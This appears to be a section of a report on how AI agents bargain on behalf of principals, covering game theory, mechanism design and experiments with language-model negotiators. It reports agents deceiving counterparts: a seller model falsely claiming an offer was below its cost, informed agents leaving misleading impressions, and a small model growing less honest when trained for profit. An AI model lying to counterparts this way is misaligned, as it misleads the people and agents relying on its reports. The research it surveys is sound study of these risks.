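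A platform can avoid part of this problem by making harmful actions impossible. On the shared machine, the owner can limit each agent's requests, block traffic aimed at the other agent, and set quotas before bargaining starts. Without the jammer, the equal split, the coco value and an equilibrium fallback all give 60 and 60 again.

If the platform cannot block an action, its operator can publish a list of actions that will not count towards a fallback, such as attacks on another agent's connection. The software that calculates the division should then use each agent's income from permitted actions, even if the agent has announced something worse. But if A can still jam B's connection after the talks fail, B's real alternative remains 30, and its principal has to decide whether to stand firm.

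## Getting truthful fallbacks from agents with private information

Even an agent that cannot lower its counterpart's fallback can misstate its own. In the running example, A gets 60 of the 100 if it reports its true fallback of 30, but 70 if it claims a fallback of 50.

B is also tempted to exaggerate. Exaggeration raises an agent's share if there is a deal, but it also raises the risk of losing the deal. If A claims 50 and B claims 55, their claims exceed the total and they lose the whole joint gain of 60. Suppose A would be sure of a deal if it were honest. It would then gain 30 over its fallback. If it claims 50 instead, it gains 40 when the deal goes through, so lying raises its expected gain if that happens more than three quarters of the time.

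An agent that knows its counterpart's claim in advance can do even better. Against an honest B, A would claim 90 and take the whole joint gain. In general, each agent's best reply is to raise its own claim until the two add up to 100, at which point each receives what it claimed. Any two claims that add up to 100 are therefore an equilibrium if each is at least as large as the agent's true fallback, so the rule no longer decides the division.

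The same problem arises in a sale. Suppose A can sell B something that is worth 100 to B. A's fallback of 30 is its cost, the lowest price it should accept, and B's fallback of 10 means that B should pay at most 90. A price of 60, halfway between these limits, splits the gain equally. A exaggerates its fallback by overstating its cost, and B does so by understating the most it would pay.

### A limit on every bargaining procedure

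A designer might hope to find a procedure in which honesty pays and no good deal fails. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none exists under the following conditions:

- A seller owns one indivisible object, and a single buyer wants it.
- Each knows its own value for the object but sees the other's as a random draw, and the two draws are independent.
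- Each value could lie anywhere in some range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both agents are risk-neutral, and the worth of money to them does not depend on who has the object.
- Either agent can stay out if, knowing its own value, it expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody else puts in money.

The theorem covers haggling, sealed bids and confidential reports to a broker. A broker could replace any procedure by asking each agent for its true value, working out how an agent with that value would have behaved, and carrying out the result. An agent with a reason to lie to this broker would also have had reason to behave differently in the original procedure. It is therefore enough to rule out procedures in which agents have no reason to lie.

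The case where the buyer's value and the seller's cost are both equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 shows why.

1. Suppose that trade happens whenever the value exceeds the cost. A buyer with value v then trades with probability v, the chance that the seller's cost is lower.
2. A buyer with a slightly higher value, v + ε, could act as if its value were v. It would trade equally often at the same prices and gain ε more each time. Honesty has to pay at least as well, so the buyer's expected gain must rise by at least vε.
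3. A buyer with value 0 must expect to gain at least 0. Adding up the increases gives a buyer with value v at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all possible buyers.
4. By the same reasoning, the seller needs an average of 1/6.
5. The two need 1/3 in total, but trade creates only 1/6 on average. Half of all pairs have something to gain, and their average gain is 1/3.

The shortfall is 1/6, which according to Myerson and Satterthwaite is also the smallest subsidy that would make full efficiency possible. That subsidy equals the entire gain from trade.

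### The best that a procedure can do

Without a subsidy, the procedure must rule out some beneficial trades, and the loss is smallest if it rules out those with the smallest gains. In the uniform case, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the average gap between value and cost among completed trades must be at least 1/2. If trade requires a gap of at least k, the average gap is (1 + 2k)/3, which reaches 1/2 when k = 1/4. The best procedure therefore allows trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4.

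This procedure creates an average gain of 9/64, which is 84 per cent of the possible 1/6. It blocks 44 per cent of the deals that would benefit both sides, but these are the least valuable ones.

A simple game achieves this result. The seller and buyer simultaneously name prices, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Chatterjee and Samuelson found an equilibrium in which a seller with cost s asks for 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. On a scale of 0 to 100, a seller with a cost of 30 asks for 45 and a buyer with a value of 90 offers 68.3, so they trade at 56.7. A seller with a cost of 50 asks for 58.3, but a buyer with a value of 70 offers only 55, so they don't trade and lose a gain of 20. Both sides exaggerate here, but no procedure designed to elicit the truth could do better on average.

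Other distributions can give worse results. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best procedure always captures at least half of the possible gains, and in some cases barely more. Earlier work had shown only that this worst case lay between 32 and 74 per cent. The guarantee applies to a procedure tailored to the exact distributions, which a designer rarely knows.

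A fixed price needs less information. If a platform sets the price at 1/2 and each side can only accept or refuse, neither gains by lying, whatever the other does. In the uniform case this captures 75 per cent of the gains, only 9 percentage points less than the best procedure. Liu and colleagues cite a 1987 proof that fixed prices, or random draws among them, are the only budget-balanced procedures with voluntary participation in which honesty is best whatever the other side does. But a badly chosen price may capture almost none of the gains.

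### When the theorem does not apply

The theorem depends on each of its conditions. If the buyer's lowest possible value is above the seller's highest possible cost, any price in between produces a trade every time. A fixed price can also work when only a few values are possible. In an example from Myerson and Satterthwaite, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, so a price of 2 produces a trade whenever the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost. The theorem applies again once every cost and value in between has some chance of occurring, however small.

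If the agents' values are correlated, one agent's report carries information about the other's value, and a designer can sometimes use this to make lying unprofitable. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) lets the worth of money depend on who has the object, and finds that efficient trade becomes possible if the agents' utilities do not respond too strongly to their private information.

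Changing the disagreement point can also remove the problem. Lecture notes from Ohio State University show this for the uniform case when each agent owns half of the good. Both agents report what the whole good is worth to them, and the one with the higher report buys the other half for a third of its own report. An agent doesn't know whether it will buy or sell, so its reasons to overstate and understate cancel out, and it does best by reporting truthfully. The good always goes to the agent that values it more.

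A company that owns a shared machine could use this by giving each agent half of the hours as its fallback. If a day is worth 0.9 to A and 0.4 to B, A pays B 0.3 for the whole day. A ends up with 0.6 instead of 0.45, and B with 0.3 instead of 0.2. However, the agents must be unable to withdraw after reporting. If the day were worth 0.85 to B, B would still receive only 0.3 and would rather have kept its half, worth 0.425.

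### Ten models with more or less information

The theory assumes that agents calculate well. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested how the behaviour of ten language models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI changes with how much they know about each other. They told every agent to maximise its own gain and usually paired each model with copies of itself. Everything the experimenters told the agents was true, so the experiment shows what happens once the problem of exaggeration has been solved.

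The study used three markets, each with three levels of disclosure. At the lowest level, agents knew only their own values.

- In resource trade, two agents swapped units of two goods in up to eight messages. Coarse disclosure told each agent which good the other preferred, and full disclosure gave the exact value of each unit. Each model played 90 markets at each level.
- In bargaining, a buyer and a seller negotiated one price in two, four or six messages. Both knew that values and costs came from the range 20 to 100. Coarse disclosure revealed whether a profitable price existed, and full disclosure gave both figures. The 15 pairs of values all allowed a profitable deal, and each side opened the talks once.
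- In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each submitted one price. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, until a bid fell below the ask. Coarse disclosure ranked the buyers by value and the sellers by cost. There were 30 markets.

For trade and auctions, the researchers measured the share of the possible total gain that the agents achieved. For bargaining, they used a normalised Nash score. With cost c, value v and price p, it is

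4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)².

An equal split scores 1, a split of 90 to 10 scores 0.36, and a failure to agree scores 0.

| Market | Model | Coarse disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource trade, % of possible gain | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| Bargaining with six messages, Nash score | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
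| | GPT-5.1 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Auction, % of possible gain | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
| | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |
| | GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |

The results are most consistent in the auction, where full disclosure lowered the total gain for nine of the ten models (all but Gemini 3.7 Flash). The agents' prices still ranked buyers and sellers almost perfectly, so the auction matched the right pairs. But sellers raised their markups and most buyers lowered their offers, so many of these pairs failed to trade. The losses were largest where even the least valuable worthwhile trade offered a big gain. An agent that sees a large gap between value and cost tries to take more of it, and in a single round no agent can revise its price.

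In resource trade, the weaker results came from counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain but lowered the total. When the second agent had the greater opportunity to make them, GPT-6 Sol made 0.63 such counteroffers per negotiation under coarse disclosure and 1.50 under full disclosure. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the possible total, while the first agent's fell by 22.5. Models that had struggled to find good trades, such as GPT-6 Luna, did better with exact values despite making more of these counteroffers. With ten goods instead of two, good trades were harder to find, and full disclosure raised the total gain for nine of the ten models.

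Full disclosure improved the bargaining score for seven models when they had six messages. Grok 4.7's score fell from 0.71 to 0.17 because the agent that opened the talks took most of the gain. The drop does not mean that value was lost, since the model's agreement rate rose from 80 to 100 per cent. With only two messages, the first agent makes a single offer that the other can accept or refuse, so in theory a fully informed proposer will take almost everything. GPT-5.1 came close to this. Its sellers got 97.3 per cent of the gain when they opened and 0.4 per cent when they responded, compared with 68.8 and 27.4 per cent under coarse disclosure.

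Erdogan and colleagues also paired four of the models with each other. All six pairings did worse in auctions under full disclosure, by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points, so the effect does not depend on agents facing copies of themselves. The tests used low reasoning effort. The error estimates also leave out how much a model's behaviour varies when it plays the same market again, so the 30-point differences in the auctions are more convincing than those of two or three points.

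In one transcript, a seller's exaggerated fallback prevented a deal. The seller, run by Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4, and the buyer, run by GPT-5.1, had a value of 26.6. Neither knew the other's figure. When the buyer offered 25, the seller replied that this was below its cost, although its private notes recorded a profit of 2.6. The buyer then estimated in its notes that the seller's cost was somewhat above 25. It made a last offer of 26, which the seller refused with the same false claim, and both ended with nothing.

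### Honesty and credulity

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, measured how often agents mislead each other in this way. Five models played both buyer and seller for ten cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice. Negotiations lasted up to six rounds, and in each round both agents sent a message and a price. Once the bid reached the ask, they traded at the midpoint of the two prices. In some negotiations both agents knew both reservation values, in others only one did, and in the rest each knew its own value and the range of the other's. Each model played 320 negotiations.

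Another model, GPT-5.2, was given the true figures and read the transcripts. It rated honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness, with 2 for an agent that withholds information without misleading. It rated credulity on a similar scale, from complete distrust to complete trust. When only one side knew both figures, that side's average honesty was between 1.01 and 1.26 for every model. Agents in these cases rarely lied outright but often gave a misleading impression. The uninformed side scored between 2.25 and 2.69 for credulity, slightly more trusting than neutral.

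Yet the uninformed side got the better deals, the opposite of what theory predicts. Uninformed buyers took 58 to 70 per cent of the gain, and uninformed sellers took 62 to 68 per cent. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed agent opened with an ambitious price and the informed agent made concessions towards it. They also say at one point that trusting agents made costly concessions, but their own figures do not support this.

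In the study, models with different honesty scores earned nearly the same average profit, but this doesn't show that lying is useless. Each model played against itself and almost every negotiation ended in a deal, so the average profit per agent had to be close to half the gain. A test of whether lying raises an agent's profit would have to match honest and dishonest agents against the same opponents.

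The researchers got clearer evidence by training a small model, Qwen3-8B, with its own profit as the main reward. Training it as a buyer lowered the price by about 45 per cent of the available gain, and training it as a seller raised the price by 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the method. Honesty fell by 0.35 points for the buyer and by up to 0.72 for the seller, although no part of the reward concerned lying. One trained seller pushed the average price above what the untrained buyer should have paid, so the buyer lost money. When the model trained against itself in both roles, it closed fewer deals than before.

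The experiment covers one small model without step-by-step reasoning, but it suggests that a company that trains its agent to earn more may also make the agent's reports less reliable. The designer of this market would not have needed honest reports, because the buyers' and sellers' ranges never overlapped. A fixed price of $2.10 for the rice would have suited every buyer and seller.

### A mediator who sees both figures

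A mediator can find a good deal without showing either agent the other's figures. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with four models on 30 of the resource markets. A third copy of the model, told to maximise the total gain, proposed one trade, and each agent privately accepted or refused it. When the mediator had the agents' exact values, it came close to the maximum. When it had coarse information or none, it did worse than agents that negotiated directly, because it could not learn anything by talking to them.

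However, the mediator in this test received the true values from the experimenters. In deployment it would have to ask the agents, and the theorem already covers brokers who receive confidential reports, so a mediator cannot remove the agents' reason to exaggerate. It can still prevent each agent from exploiting the other's exact figures and run the best available procedure.

The mediator has to follow that procedure even when it blocks a deal that would benefit both sides. In the uniform case, for example, it has to block a trade when it learns that the cost is 0.5 and the value is 0.6. The Ohio State University notes explicitly assume that the referee sticks to the rules even after learning everyone's values. A language model told to maximise the total gain would propose the trade anyway, and agents that expect this can exaggerate with less risk of losing the deal.

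The mediator's own interests matter too. Myerson and Satterthwaite analysed a profit-maximising broker. In the uniform case, this broker allows trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/2. The resulting trades capture half of the possible gains, and the broker keeps half of those.

Who can act as mediator depends on who governs the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of shared governance. If one organisation governs every agent, it can often read both fallbacks from its own records instead of asking for them. If several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, they can appoint a mediator together. Agents that meet on the open internet have no common authority to appoint one.

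### Coarse disclosure

The best-tested remedy is to tell agents only that a profitable deal exists, or only how the other side ranks the options, which gives them less to exploit than full disclosure. In the study of ten models, this clearly beat full disclosure in auctions and helped some models in simple trades, but it usually did worse in bargaining with six messages or in trades with many goods. A designer should test it with the actual models and market before relying on it.

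Whoever sends the coarse message has to know the agents' true costs and values, as the experimenters did in these tests. If the message is based on the agents' own reports, the agents can still gain by exaggerating. A seller whose cost is 30 can report 60, and if it hears that a profitable deal exists, it learns that the buyer reported a value above 60. If the seller can repeat the question with different figures, seven answers are enough to find the buyer's limit when it is a whole number between 1 and 100. A platform should answer only once per negotiation and hold the agents to what they reported.

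### Proof of an outside offer

The theorem assumes that agents cannot prove their values, but sometimes they can. If A says that another customer will pay 50, B can ask to see the signed offer. This guards against the usual lie, which is to overstate a fallback, because an agent with no such offer has nothing to show. If B knows that A could easily have shown an offer, B can also treat A's failure to show one as a sign that there is none.

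The proof covers only fallbacks that are offers from third parties. A company usually has no document that a counterpart would trust to show its internal costs or what a purchase is worth to it. An offer could also come from a friendly company that never intends to honour it, or expire before the talks end. The platform can reduce these risks by asking the third party whether the offer is still open. It should then treat a genuine offer as an outside option, not as the fallback.

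The two bargaining studies gave agents no documents to show, so they provide no evidence on whether language models would ask for proof or recognise a forgery.

### Penalties for false claims

A penalty can deter exaggeration if an auditor sometimes discovers the truth. Under the equal split, each unit of exaggeration earns half a unit. If the auditor checks a fraction q of deals and always finds the true fallback, the fine per unit of exaggeration must be at least 1/(2q). With one audit in ten deals, A's false claim of 50 requires a fine of at least 100, the value of the whole deal. Frequent audits or deposits paid in advance are more practical than very large fines.

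Honest estimates can also be wrong, so the rules must allow some margin of error, and every agent can exaggerate up to that margin without being fined. The auditor must be able to see the principal's contracts and accounts, and someone must be able to collect the fine. An organisation can arrange this for its own agents, and a marketplace can require it as a condition of entry, but on the open internet an agent that owes a fine may disappear.

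None of these experiments fined agents for lying. The study of honesty suggests that auditing could take little effort, because a language model flagged misleading claims when given the transcript and the true figures. Obtaining those figures is harder than checking claims against them.

### Trusted hardware

Sometimes an agent has to reveal a secret to show what a deal is worth. An inventor, for example, may have to explain an idea to an investor, who could then use it without paying. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes that both sides send agents into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read or change. The inventor's agent reveals everything there. If the agents agree, the program releases the invention and the payment together; otherwise, it deletes the whole exchange.

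Suppose the invention is worth 100 with the investor and 30 without. Without protection, the inventor reveals nothing and keeps 30, while the investor gets nothing. Inside the protected environment, the agents use the Nash rule with fallbacks of 30 and 0, which gives the inventor 65 and the investor 35. The agents' errors do limited damage if the investor caps its agent's budget and the inventor's agent refuses low offers.

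The proposal also allows for dishonest hardware providers. Several providers each hold part of an encrypted secret, and k of them would have to collude to steal it. If each breach is noticed with probability p and the penalty is C, the secret is safe up to a value of

kC(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ.

With three colluding providers and a 20 per cent chance of noticing each breach, this is 2.9 times the penalty. Stephenson and colleagues acknowledge that hardware attacks could still expose secrets.

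This keeps the invention secret but does not make the inventor's agent report its fallback truthfully. The investor's agent can inspect the invention, but in the model, the inventor's fallback is a known share of the invention's value. If the inventor's agent claims a fallback of 50 instead of 30, it gets 75 instead of 65, the same gain of 10 that A made by lying. The hardware can still support other remedies, since agents could use it to show confidential offers and accounts without letting the counterpart keep a copy, and a mediator's program could run on it with rules that nobody can change after seeing the reports.

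The agents also have to respond sensibly to the protection. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) asked ten models to act for an inventor answering an investor's questions. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed. They ran 2,000 trials with ten inventions. The prompt described the environment, with no real protected hardware involved, and in some trials a tool reported whether a security check had passed.

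| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not protected | 0.303 |
| The environment is protected | 0.445 |
| It is protected, and the check passed | 0.468 |
| It is protected, but the check failed | 0.091 |

A failed check made all ten models more cautious. A passed check had mixed effects. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o's dropped by 0.531. Many models also revealed more just because they were told in the prompt that the environment was safe, which a dishonest operator could exploit. A principal should therefore not leave the model to decide whether revealing the secret is safe. Ordinary software can run the check first and give the agent the secret only if the check passes.

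## Agents that follow different ideas of fairness

Two honest agents that know each other's payoffs and fallbacks can still fail to agree if they divide gains by different rules. Suppose, in the example of the computing day, A's developer chose the Nash rule and B's developer chose the egalitarian rule. A asks for 66.7 per cent of the day and B asks for 38.2 per cent. The demands total 104.9 per cent, and if neither agent lowers its demand, both end with nothing.

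If each developer had chosen the other rule, A would ask for 61.8 per cent and B for 33.3, leaving 4.9 per cent of the day unclaimed. Different rules therefore block a deal only when each agent follows the rule that gives it more. This is likely if principals choose the rules, because each can work out in advance which rule favours it.

Agents can also agree on a rule but not on the disagreement point. On the shared machine, A might use what each agent would earn with no schedule as the fallback, while B uses what each would earn under last year's schedule. Both split the gain equally, but A asks for 60 of the 100 and B asks for 55.

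### Agents trained on different norms

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies clashes between different ideas of fairness, using small agents that learn by trial and error. It starts from games in which two players earn something only if they choose the same option, such as Bach or Stravinsky, where the options are two concerts.

| Game | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky | They choose differently |
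|---|---|---|---|
| Pure coordination | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Symmetric bargaining problem | 3, 2 | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Asymmetric bargaining problem | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

In pure coordination, neither player cares which concert they attend. In the symmetric problem they do care, but a coin toss that both can see gives each an average of 2.5 and satisfies the utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash rules.

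The asymmetric problem has no such obvious answer. The utilitarian rule picks Bach because its payoffs total 5 rather than 4. The egalitarian rule picks Stravinsky because the worse-off player gets 2 rather than 1. The Nash rule picks a coin toss because the average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 have a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. Stastny and colleagues call each of these rules a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes for the players jointly. Normative disagreement arises when developers independently train agents on conflicting welfare functions.

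Some demands are unfair by every reasonable standard. Suppose the two possible agreements have payoffs (15, 10) and (1, 11), and the second player insists on (1, 11). A welfare function is impartial if swapping the players does not change the score, so (1, 11) must score the same as (11, 1). Both players do better under (15, 10) than under (11, 1), so no impartial and efficient standard supports the second player's demand. A designer could use this test to tell selfishness from a sincere disagreement about fairness, but it requires a common unit of utility. If we multiply the second player's payoffs by ten, the agreements become (15, 100) and (1, 110), and the argument fails because the first player does better under the swapped agreement, (110, 1), than under (15, 100).

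The experiments compared two kinds of game. The Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting grid game each have one obvious way to cooperate, while repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky and a modified coin game have several. In the modified coin game, the agents can take a "cooperation" coin only by stepping on it together, and it benefits one of them more. Each "disagreement" coin is available to only one agent. Always sharing the cooperation coin maximises the total payoff. Under a welfare function that also penalises inequality, the agent that benefits less can sometimes take a disagreement coin.

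One training method produced agents that cooperate by maximising a given welfare function and punish partners that depart from this. Agents from separate training runs usually cooperated in the games with one obvious solution. In the asymmetric games, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse. In the modified coin game, some agents punished their partner's attempts at equality as cheating.

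Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept a set of welfare functions. When a partner behaves unexpectedly, such an agent checks whether the partner is following another function in the agent's set. If so, the agent picks again at random from the set instead of punishing the partner. The table gives scores for the modified coin game. A score of 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the two welfare functions, and 0 is the disagreement point the researchers specified, in which the agents stop each other from collecting anything.

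| One agent accepts | Other accepts only the total | Other accepts only the equality-minded function | Other accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Only the equality-minded function | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two agents, each following a different single norm, scored 0.12 in one arrangement and 0.92 when they swapped roles. The reason is probably the same as in the computing example. If the favoured agent cares only about the total, it punishes its partner for taking disagreement coins. If the favoured agent cares about equality, it would let its partner take those coins, but the partner does not want them.

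When one of the clashing agents accepted both norms, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. When the agents already agreed, flexibility lowered the score slightly, from 0.82 to 0.69 in one case. In theory, flexibility should not have made either agent worse off, so the agents were probably misreading each other some of the time.

Training may not produce the norm that the developer intended. In repeated Bach or Stravinsky, some agents trained on a utilitarian welfare function learned the egalitarian outcome instead, and the researchers discarded them. Another training method used no explicit welfare function. Its runs settled on different efficient outcomes, and agents from different runs then failed to coordinate with each other.

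The researchers also found a limit that better training cannot remove. An agent that accepts both norms ends up following the equality-minded one whenever its partner accepts nothing else, so a partner gains by accepting only one norm. If each agent insists on the norm it prefers, and both norms are equilibria, neither agent can get more than it would under the other's norm. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, a first player that insists on Bach against a partner that insists on Stravinsky gets at most 2. If it could get more, it would gain by breaking the Stravinsky norm when its partner followed that norm, so the norm would not be an equilibrium. The partner gets at most 1 for the same reason. The result can be far worse if both norms prescribe lasting punishment, because the agents may end up punishing each other indefinitely.

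These agents knew each other's rewards exactly, which real agents rarely do.

### Tests with newer agents

Later studies tested language models in similar games. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), GPT-4 did well in a version of Bach or Stravinsky with a partner that always chose the same option, but badly with one that alternated between the options, as people usually do. *FAIRGAME* (2025) found that coordination dropped sharply when prompts gave the agents selfish personalities. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) found that results also varied much more across languages and models than in the Prisoner's Dilemma. That fits the 2021 finding that games with several ways to cooperate are harder.

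These studies varied the models, personalities and languages, but not the agents' standards of fairness. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) comes closer to doing so by giving a language-model agent an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism, and having it negotiate with another agent over scarce hospital resources. But the hostile partner in this design favours certain demographic groups over patients with greater clinical need, so that pairing tests resistance to bias rather than negotiation between agents with different but defensible views of fairness.

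An agent can also try to find out how flexible its partner is. In *ConventionPlay* (2026), agents first probe for a more valuable way of coordinating and then commit to one. They gained 10 to 50 per cent with partners that could adapt and lost at most 5 per cent with partners that could not. However, the agents and their partners were collaborating, so both benefited from a better convention. In bargaining, an agent probing for a better division looks the same as one trying to exploit its counterpart.

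### Accepting less without rewarding the demand

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a principle in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). An agent should accept a bargain that it considers unfair to itself only if its counterpart also does worse than under the bargain the agent considers fair. In his example, both agents get 8 without a deal. The first thinks 12 each is fair, while the second wants 13 for itself and 11 for the first. If the first agent accepted 11, with 13 for the second, it would reward agents for skewing their ideas of fairness. It could accept 10, with 11 for the second, without creating that incentive, because the second would get less than the 12 it could have had.

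Each agent lists such bargains, starting from the one it considers fair, and the two settle on the best bargain that appears on both lists. Suppose A and B can divide 100 and get nothing without a deal. A thinks a fair split is 60 for A and 40 for B, while B thinks it is 50 each. In one of Yudkowsky's lists, an agent gives up 2 of its own payoff for every 1 that its counterpart loses. If both agents use lists like that, A gets 40, B gets 30, and 30 of the 100 is lost. If each instead gives up 10 for every 1, A gets about 49, B gets about 39, and about 12 is lost.

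Stuart Armstrong suggested in reply that each agent receive what the other considers its fair share. A would get 50 and B would get 40, with only 10 lost. This is the same upper limit that Stastny and colleagues later derived for agents that insist on different norms. But another reader pointed out that A gets 50 whatever it thinks B deserves, so it could claim that B deserves only 20 and lose nothing. Yudkowsky's version gives A a reason not to do this by imposing a small penalty for every step away from fairness.

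When agents divide money, they can only strike a bargain that leaves both with less by throwing some of the money away. Yudkowsky later proposed that an agent instead accept an unfair demand with a probability just low enough to make the demand unprofitable. If A demands 60 out of 100 when B considers 50 fair, B accepts with a probability just under 50/60, or 5/6. A then expects slightly less than 50, so it would have done better to ask for 50. B expects about 33.

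More generally, if B thinks A should gain f over its fallback and A demands a larger gain d, B accepts with a probability just below f/d. The probability should fall further below f/d as the demand grows, so that A expects less the more it asks for. The formula uses only the ratio of A's gains, which does not depend on the unit of A's utility, so the method also works with learned reward scores. In the computing example, B considers 61.8 per cent of the day fair for A and A asks for 66.7 per cent, so B accepts with a probability just under 0.93.

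### What sincere agents lose

In the example with 100 to divide, B's best policy depends on why A demands 60. A might believe 60 is fair and never ask for less, or it might look at B's policy and ask for whatever gets it the most. The table shows B's expected gain in each case.

| B's policy | A sincerely insists on 60 | A asks for whatever pays best |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse anything below 50 | 0 | 50 |
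| Accept 40 with a probability just under 5/6 | 33 | 50 |
| Accept any offer | 40 | almost 0 |

Accepting with some probability is never worse for B than rigid refusal. It protects B from an insincere A, but gives B about 7 less than full concession would if A is sincere. If every counterpart were either sincere or willing to exploit full concession, this policy would do better than full concession as long as more than about 12 per cent of them were exploiters.

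The agents' combined loss is larger. One time in six they lose the whole 100, an average loss of about 17, even though neither is trying to exploit the other. If B instead proposes 50 each, A thinks B deserves only 40 and accepts with probability 4/5. Each agent then expects 40, and the average combined loss is 20, again without any attempt at exploitation. Both results are far better than the certain loss of 100 under mutual refusal, but agents that meet frequently have good reason to look for a shared standard.

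The method also depends on the disagreement point. In the running example, the fallbacks are 30 for A and 10 for B, and the equal split gives A 60. If A demands 70, its gain over its fallback rises from 30 to 40, so B should accept with a probability just under 3/4. If B ignored A's fallback and accepted with probability 60/70, A would expect 64.3 from demanding 70, which is more than the 60 it gets from the equal split. Conversely, if A's fallback is really 50 but B believes it is 30, 70 is A's equal split, and B will reject a fair offer about a quarter of the time.

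A counterpart must not be able to repeat a demand after a refusal. If A could demand 60 twice, with a new random draw each time, the probability that B accepts at least once would be 35/36, and A would expect to get about 58. Yudkowsky gives a similar warning about a buyer that can get the same offer next door. A software agent may have copies that A could ask instead, so all copies should give the same answer to the same demand. The platform could make the draw, since A cannot otherwise check that B used the stated probability. B must also be unable to change its mind after a refusal, when accepting 40 looks better than getting nothing.

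### Who sets a shared standard

Agents avoid these losses if they all follow the same rule. A developer can train its agents to follow it, or a marketplace can make it a condition of entry. Either way, the choice of rule favours some principals over others. In the computing example, A's principal would favour the utilitarian rule, which gives A 75 per cent of the day, and B's principal would favour the egalitarian rule, which gives A 62 per cent. A company that is sometimes in A's position and sometimes in B's has less at stake in the choice. A marketplace that earns a commission on completed deals has more interest in agreement than in the division, and may choose a rule that favours the side it finds harder to attract.

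The standard has to say how to determine the fallbacks, or agents on the shared machine will still ask for 60 and 55. It should also apply to payoffs, not to the goods themselves. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a test in which two agents divide 100 units each of two goods. Each agent values its preferred good at 2 per unit and the other at 1, and each prefers a different good. Splitting both goods equally gives each agent 150, but each would get 200 by taking all of the good it prefers. The paper predicts that language models will tend towards the equal split unless the protocol guides them.

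Once most agents follow a standard, a single agent may gain by departing from it. Anthropic tested something similar in September 2026, when 201 of its employees used agents to swap books. It told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half to also try to get everyone a book they liked. According to Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön*, the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, a sixth of the gain from using a stronger model. The temptation to depart from a standard may be greater in a price negotiation, where every unit one side gains comes from the other.

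Departures from a fairness standard can be hard to see in the overall results. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that people made concessions for the sake of fairness, language models accepted most offers, and agents built to maximise their gains often refused. Yet groups that bargained differently could earn similar totals, so a marketplace has to examine individual offers to detect departures. *Conditional Graph Diffusion for Negotiation Support* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that training alone cannot reliably make agents behave fairly, and that software should enforce the standard during the negotiation.

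In October 2026, the Financial Times reported in *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* that Anthropic was consulting law firms. According to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*, two people familiar with Anthropic's thinking said the company wanted to learn how lawyers represent a client while respecting a fair outcome. It was also considering how often agents should consult their users, and how they could judge other agents' reliability without becoming increasingly suspicious. These details come from unnamed sources, and Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times. Anthropic had said publicly in April that the legal and policy frameworks for models that make deals on people's behalf did not yet exist.

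Lawyers are a useful comparison because they owe loyalty to one side and still accept limits on how they treat the other. But they can lose their licence for breaking those limits and often face the same opponents again. An agent on an open marketplace may face neither constraint. Realtid reports that Anthropic's researchers also considered certification for agents, and pointed to the duty of American stockbrokers to seek the best available price. But that duty protects the broker's own client and doesn't determine how two brokers should divide a gain between their clients.

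Anthropic has reportedly also explored having users sign a digital document that states the agent's instructions and the rules it must follow. If the document includes the bargaining rule and the source of each fallback, two agents can discover a mismatch before they bargain and ask their principals to resolve it. A principal could also use the document to declare that its agent will accept nothing below 60, though the signature would prove only that the instruction is genuine, not that 60 is fair.

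## Commitments, and limiting the damage when bargaining fails

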